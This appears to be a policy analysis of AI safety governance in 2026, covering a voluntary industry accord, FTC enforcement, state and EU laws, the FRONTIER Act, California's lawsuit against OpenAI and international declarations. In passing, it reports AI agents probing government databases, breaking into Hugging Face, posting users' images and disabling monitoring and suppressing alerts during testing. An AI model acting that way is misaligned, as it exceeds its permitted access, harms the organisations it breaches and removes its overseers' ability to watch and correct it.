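A newer set of principles is further from law. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to an audience including executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle assigns developers and deployers a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the drafters did not design the principles to shape a future regulatory system.

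### Can the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

The accord has no enforcement clause, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to act on it under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under long-standing FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their choices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly approves of the accord, relays the argument that publishing the commitment exposes companies to a deception case if they break it.

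When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings a case against a company for misleading people, the company usually settles. It accepts an order to stop the deception and often to submit to outside assessments for many years, and it can face heavy penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken promises about its users' privacy. The FTC later accused it of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. A voluntary promise can therefore become binding on one company, but only after the company has broken it and the FTC has brought a case.

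How well the FTC could enforce the accord depends on the kind of breach. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards when none had, that would be a false statement of fact, and the FTC could prove it from the company's records. If an auditor did come, but for five days and with access to one model, the developer could reply that it had kept its word, because the accord requires no particular length or depth of audit. The FTC would then have to show that customers reasonably expected more.

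A developer could also announce that it was leaving the accord. People who had relied on the old promise might still have a complaint, but nobody would be misled from then on. Deception law mainly makes companies truthful about their safety work without making them do more of it, and it gives them a reason to word their promises vaguely.

The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this sort, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed the agency's main shortcut for recovering consumers' money in court. A signatory would therefore risk an order and bad publicity long before it risked a payment as large as Facebook's.

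Developers that never signed the accord have made no promise for the FTC to enforce. The Cato Institute suggests courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry custom and hold these developers to it. In a lawsuit over an accident, for instance, a judge could ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. Such a standard would have to develop case by case, and the institute expects delays.

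It also raises the opposite concern, that officials could use a vague commitment too freely. Nobody has defined "robust" controls or stated whether a favourable audit protects a company from prosecution. The government might also turn to other tools, such as the export controls it used in June to restrict Anthropic's models.

The FTC is already investigating AI companies, but not to enforce the accord. It disclosed the investigation on 30 September, a day after the signing, but AI Central reports that the investigation began weeks earlier. According to the newsletter, the agency is examining how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained a series of incidents with AI agents, and what the companies disclosed about them. OpenAI's agents had probed government databases, including those of Australia's national healthcare system, and had posted users' images on public websites without the company's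 knowledge.

The FTC plans to demand documents and compel executives to testify, and its demands extend to METR, which investigated several of the incidents. This gives outside testing new legal weight, because an evaluator's private notes could become evidence against a developer, and it could make developers more cautious about what they show evaluators. The details of the investigation come second-hand from AI Central, which opposes the leading developers' campaign for safety rules, so they need confirmation from the FTC.

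Much would depend on the agency's leadership. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the developers' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors. He may be willing to punish a company that lied about its safeguards, but he seems unlikely to use the accord to push the whole industry towards stricter tests.

### What became of earlier promises

The White House had collected voluntary commitments from AI companies before. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to measures that included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Nine more companies joined later.

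In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments down into a detailed scoring rubric and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was 52%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure visible compliance. A company that guards its weights well but has good reasons not to explain how would still score zero, so the 17% does not prove that the industry left its models unprotected. But customers and officials could not tell careful companies from careless ones, and the low scorers faced no penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. The 2026 accord requires an outside audit, which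 the companies had not promised in that form in 2023, but it does not require them to publish the findings.

A company can also withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. It removed the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

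Anthropic reasoned that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave less careful ones to set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Delaying alone also brings the worst payoff in the two-developer game. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Its competitors could all make the same argument, in which case no developer would pause.

Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with the change, because he asked for coordination rather than for one company to slow down alone. Still, the episode shows that a pledge gives little protection in the situation it was written for. Anthropic changed its policy openly, so a deception case would have had little basis. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which outsiders can criticise but which do not by themselves stop a release.

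### Who should write the rules?

Critics fear that the companies behind the accord and the Authority will write rules that suit themselves. AI Central makes this argument about the line on codification. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the six signatories would already comply with requirements they had helped define, while smaller companies would have to build the same structure from nothing. If audits, a checking team and a board committee cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

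Smaller developers already complain of being left out. The Cato Institute objects that they had no part in shaping the accord's rules, which may one day govern them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described smaller labs as unhappy with the secrecy of the federal testing framework in August. Some people who spoke to The Information feared that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

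So far, though, the evidence fits the view that the large developers wanted weak rules better than the view that they wanted rules to exclude rivals. A voluntary accord does not raise the costs of a company that ignores it, and the Authority would probably assess its own founders first. If the large developers mainly wanted to burden their rivals, a compulsory licence would have served them better. AI Central itself notes that the companies agreed to less than they had publicly demanded. This could mean that they never wanted strict rules, or that they took what a reluctant president would accept. Their lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence, particularly their position on exempting small developers.

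The case for letting developers take part rests on their expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations article acknowledges that the people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector. The staff who build a model know where its safeguards are likely to fail, and a regulator without that knowledge could require useless tests.

Developers do not have all the relevant expertise. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and knowledge of how to defend against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Outside evaluators have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards that the company had missed. Developers alone control access to their models and records, but a law could give others access.

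Developers' expertise makes them worth consulting about a test, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether the test is strict enough. FINRA partly separates these roles. Brokers help run it, but public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board, and the SEC has final authority over its rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, even this balance can shift as public members acquire conflicts of interest.

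The article therefore proposes a stricter division for AI. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that any evaluator could use, but they would not fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Under the plan reported in September, the three companies would create the body that sets those definitions, and no public agency would have to approve them. Congress could add independent funding and a public supervisor. According to Tam's *United States*, several bipartisan bills for compulsory audits, incident reports and testing before release were pending in late November, and none had become law.

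## How testing practices become law

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have moved faster than Congress and have laws on frontier AI. Australia's government has announced one. These laws mostly require something that leading developers already did voluntarily, such as publishing a safety framework. None of them prescribes a particular test or a pass mark.

| Law or plan | Main duties | Who checks | Start | Earlier voluntary practice |
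|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers' own adversarial testing and safety frameworks |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments at release, report critical incidents | The attorney general; incident reports go to the state's emergency office | 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks and the reports that companies publish with new models |
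| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | 1 January 2027 | The same, by way of California's law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus independent audits | Outside auditors | Audits from 2028 | Outside evaluation by invitation |
| Australia's plan | Security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, published frameworks | A new regulator, with the Australian AI Safety Institute | Not set | Frameworks and outside evaluation |

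American state AI laws build on one another. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, credits California with the core disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt.

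Penalties vary much more than duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to 3% of that revenue ($600 million) in the EU, but 0.005% per violation in California. In the two-developer game, a fine as small as California's would rarely outweigh the gain from releasing first.

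### Europe's general duties and detailed code

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament added some. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. Negotiators kept the legal duties but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses such a risk.

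Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must test them adversarially by trying to make them misbehave. Few such protocols existed when the Act passed, so the details were left to the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from about 1,000 participants, and published the final version on 10 July 2025 after three drafts.

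Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does, without the help that following the Code gives signatories.

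The Code also goes further than the Act on outside testing. Signatories promise to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. The Commission can therefore act on a bad test result, which no American institute can do under its testing agreements. But it has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how willing it is to use them against a leading developer.

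### A safety framework's route into law

The idea of a safety framework came partly from evaluators. In September 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, published a case for "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic adopted the first one the same month. Anthropic named levels of dangerous ability and promised to test for them and to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months.

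At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

California's SB 53 made the framework a legal duty for large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

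| | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | Each company, with outside input as appropriate | Each developer | Each developer, which must define measurable tiers and justify them |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause | Do not develop or deploy | Whatever the framework says | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
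| Outside testing | Some, by arrangement | Consider it as appropriate | Describe how the company uses it | Required, with exceptions |
| Changing the framework | Anthropic decides | Each company decides | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days | Send the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation | Reputation | Up to $1 million per violation | Reputation, and a fine if the developer also breaks the Act |

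In the Seoul commitments, AI developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. California's law does not include that promise. It requires a developer to describe how it uses test results in deciding whether to release a model, but does not require any particular decision. It does, however, legally require the developer to follow its own framework. The EU Code kept a version of the Seoul promise, and its signatories must explain to a regulator why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

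Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that can break into hospital networks unless an outside team has tried and failed to defeat the safeguards. The developer's new model turns out to have this ability, and the outside team defeats its safeguards, but the developer releases it anyway. The release breaks the developer's promise under the Seoul commitments. It also violates California law, and the developer risks a fine of up to $1 million. In Europe, the Commission could also restrict the model.

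Under SB 53, the developer could delete the condition from its framework before releasing the model, as long as it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent this. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Code handles this better, because a signatory that rewrote its framework would still have to show that the risk was acceptable.

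### From audits to licensed verifiers

Third-party audits entered American law more slowly than frameworks did. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A July 2025 version of SB 53 delayed the audits until 2030, and legislators removed them before passing the bill. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

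Two other California bills were meant to create the profession needed for such audits. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither passed in 2025. When Lehane listed the states' contributions in July 2026, he still credited Illinois with independent verification.

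The most developed version is in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside check. An auditor would assess whether a developer had followed its own framework, and an independent verification organisation (IVO) would assess whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The second check matters more because a developer can pass the first with an undemanding framework.

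According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the yearly audit would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would need an IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs, which could see unredacted records at any time. They would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a test that leaves much to judgement.

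The bill would link a bad finding to a power to stop the developer, a link the embedded evaluators of 2026 lack. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a final one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on these grounds, so it could not use export controls as it did against Anthropic in June.

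The full text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also settles several points that evaluators had to negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic. Auditors would have a right to timely access to records, systems and staff. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer could still forbid auditors to copy documents or take them off the premises. It could also redact the published report, but would have to explain each redaction and give the government the unredacted text.

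Some of the evaluators' problems would remain. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so verifiers could compete by being lenient. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that says it developed the independent verification model, expects verifiers to stay honest because the government could revoke their licences. It also wants officials to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether verifiers were staying independent.

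Verification would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of that year. Developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If that licence came in March 2028, the duty would begin in March 2029.

The July bill was already narrower than the discussion draft of 4 June, which would have required every large developer to hire a licensed IVO, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* explains. The bill kept that requirement only for the very largest developers and left the others with an ordinary audit.

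Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Like other unfinished bills, it lapses in January 2027.

Much of the dispute concerns pre-emption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. The July bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her revision would make the federal requirements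 a minimum, whereas the July version would probably have stopped states from requiring stricter audits than Congress had chosen.

### Did incidents supply the votes?

Accidents did not win the votes for the laws already passed, though testing may have supplied their content. All of these laws passed before the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 before the federal draft of 4 June 2026.

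Legislators could still have been responding to an earlier shock. ChatGPT's success changed the European debate, but it was a product launch that made AI seem powerful, not an accident that had hurt anyone.

The evidence on content is stronger. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators noted that major developers had already voluntarily adopted safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and that not all of them reported consistently. This comes close to stating directly that the law takes over a voluntary practice. The federal bill then copied California's wording, requiring a framework in the same nine words quoted above and also giving developers 30 days to justify a material change.

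Joint testing contributed less to legislation than individual companies' policies did. A framework describes how one company manages its own risks, and SB 53 does not require developers to compare results or use the same test. The government institutes' three joint exercises had no obvious effect on any of the state laws. SB 53 does require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so shared test guidance could gain some influence that way, but a developer could comply by describing very little.

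AI companies lobbied more against new burdens than against rules that matched their existing practices. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group to study AI governance (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). SB 53 followed the group's emphasis on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it, partly because it would require companies to keep doing what they already did.

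A law that requires only what developers have already promised is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure. It is still useful because it covers competitors that never made the promise and penalises developers that break it.

Testing also seems to be used to replace rules. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing, a month after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements with it. The institute's work probably did not decide the matter, because his main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, not by how people used them. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators granted only a small part of this, allowing developers to satisfy the incident-reporting rules by following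 equivalent federal ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI was more favourable to legislation. Lehane supported mandatory independent audits and incident reports, but objected to states conducting "highly technical reviews" that he thought federal experts should handle. He also warned that states might add provisions to win votes. OpenAI thus accepted duties like those already in state law, but wanted the more demanding work done by a federal centre that had little money and no power to compel anyone. OpenAI may sincerely have believed that the expertise was federal, but this position would also burden it least in the near term.

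Politics explains better than testing which bills survived. Utah's HB 286 was much like California's SB 53. It would have covered developers above the same computing threshold, placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, and required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's legislators could draw on the same company frameworks and test results as California's, but they had a Republican majority and a Republican president who objected.

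*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce the bill. If it passes in 2027 with little change, the summer's accidents may be the reason, though a change in the White House's attitude could also explain it.

New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators accepted changes that brought the text close to California's SB 53, which has no such ban. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

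Colorado weakened a different kind of law, its 2024 AI Act, which covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

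In December 2025 the Australian government set aside earlier proposals for mandatory AI guardrails and chose to rely mostly on existing laws. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate after all and released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) traces each of the six planned duties to a letter from a parliamentary committee dated 12 October.

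Here the same government reversed its position within a year, after an incident affected its own systems. It could borrow the duties, since published frameworks and independent evaluation were already familiar from other countries and from company practice. But it has not yet published a draft law, defined a frontier AI company, said how much access evaluators would get, or set the penalties. Developers will have many chances to influence those details once public anger has faded.

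In the United States, the accidents came too late to explain the original FRONTIER Act. Although the bill's text is time-stamped 22 July, the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, the discussion draft already contained independent verification and incident reporting in early June. Obernolte's reasons for the bill, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), were protection from catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership, none of which depended on the accidents.

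Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico, as relayed by Lau and colleagues. By then Democrats had won both chambers, and more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll had said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The election probably explains the revision's more generous treatment of state laws, and the accidents probably explain the wider incident reporting. The new audits address a question METR was studying at Anthropic that same month, but the timing is weak evidence that METR's work inspired them.

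### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The case is the first major test of a state's power to act against a frontier developer whose safety testing has gone wrong. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

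The state's strongest source is OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks on others. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

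One claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety work, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a much older legal concept that covers conduct harming a whole community. Neither claim is based on SB 53, although the law had been in force since January.

A probable reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents at Hugging Face stole code. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Prosecutors would have had to prove that increase, which would have been hard, before they could show that OpenAI had broken a reporting duty. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists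 loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, so a similar break-in would more easily qualify under the federal bill.

California had another binding instrument. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Bonta signed an agreement with the company that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The committee did not prevent the break-in, and neither of the two reported claims is for breach of that agreement.

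The fines alone would hardly matter to OpenAI. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. But a court might count far more violations, such as one for each misleading statement, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

A court order could make voluntary testing guidance binding on one company. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. A judge who granted this would have to define what counts as secure, and could borrow from the voluntary practices that federal agencies published in October. OpenAI could then be punished for not following them. A coalition of 15 states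 has also demanded answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, so other attorneys general would have a reason to copy the suit if it succeeds.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found. The defence has some basis, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations. But it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public, and carelessness by other developers does little to excuse OpenAI if the danger was foreseeable. No court has ruled on either claim. The public nuisance claim is the less certain of the two, because the state has to persuade a judge that possible harm to people across California outweighs the social value of the testing.

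OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators on the day Bonta sued. The suit cannot have prompted them, because negotiations began in September. ITPro nonetheless attributes the agreements to political pressure, which OpenAI faced from several governments after the July accident.

The case may make developers warier of disclosing failures, since OpenAI's published findings and its answers to investigators became evidence against it. SB 53 and the New York law depend on companies reporting their own failures, and a company that expects each report to be used in a complaint has a reason to look less hard for failures or describe them less clearly. Australia's parliamentary committee recommended limits on how the government may use information that a frontier developer volunteers about an incident. The government did not mention such limits when it announced its plan, but it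 has accepted the incident review's recommendation to explore them.

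## Agreements between countries

California and the EU can fine developers that do business in their jurisdictions, but they cannot make another country test the models that its own companies and agencies use. That would take an agreement between countries. In the autumn of 2026, groups of governments issued two declarations on frontier AI, and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue. None of the three is legally binding. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets them exempt national security work.

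### Two declarations in seven weeks

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Leaders of 21 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, endorsed it, as did the president of the European Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds.

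The leaders neither defined those thresholds nor created the institution. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, many by video link, for talks that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also signed, as did four civil society organisations.

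The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They will publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers also agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and intend to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

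According to ABC Color, the French presidency described the call as the first to unite companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since 16 companies had already made commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. The reported Paris terms do not include those companies' promise to hold back models whose risks were too high.

Several participants did not sign. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the EU had no official representative. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on the official list. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different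 approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit notes that China, the United States, Google and Meta had not signed either.

The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group CeSIA also said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

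The passage closest to a duty is a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. Its effect therefore varies by country. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU's AI Act already binds developers, so the commitment adds little. In a country whose authorities have set no standards, developers have nothing to comply with. A government may also have mixed motives when it oversees developers. Shortly before signing, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the ten companies.

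The wording has still become firmer. In an earlier statement of intent published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments wrote of "endeavoring to promote" compatible methods and of steps that "may include" joint evaluations. In Paris they wrote "we commit". But the Government of the Netherlands published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) under the heading "Diplomatic statement", a form that does not create legal duties. The published versions of the text also differ. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent aims, while the Canadian version omits it.

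Experience of joint testing does little to explain which countries signed the September statement or the Paris call. Of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes, only Canada and France were on the first list of signatories to the Paris call. Britain, which coordinates the network and helped lead its joint tests, endorsed neither declaration at launch. The United States didn't either, although the network based its guidance mainly on an American draft. Norway, which was not a founding member, helped launch the September statement and signed the Paris call. This fits the early studies that Peter Haas reviewed, in which governments guarded their autonomy over technical matters as closely as over security.

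Testing had more influence on what the signatories agreed to do than on their demand for action. The Paris call names the network as a way to make evaluation results comparable across countries. The demand for action came more from accidents, since the September signatories pointed to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

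Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent said at the time that they wanted above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation had followed.

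In September, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions as candid and constructive. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed to hold regular exchanges and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

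The Chinese account has the same substance but a different emphasis. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it respected the American wording, but the ministry kept using "artificial intelligence". Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Trump administration has shown no comparable interest in a UN role and did not join the September statement that proposed one.

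By 11 November, Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the session planned for November took place.

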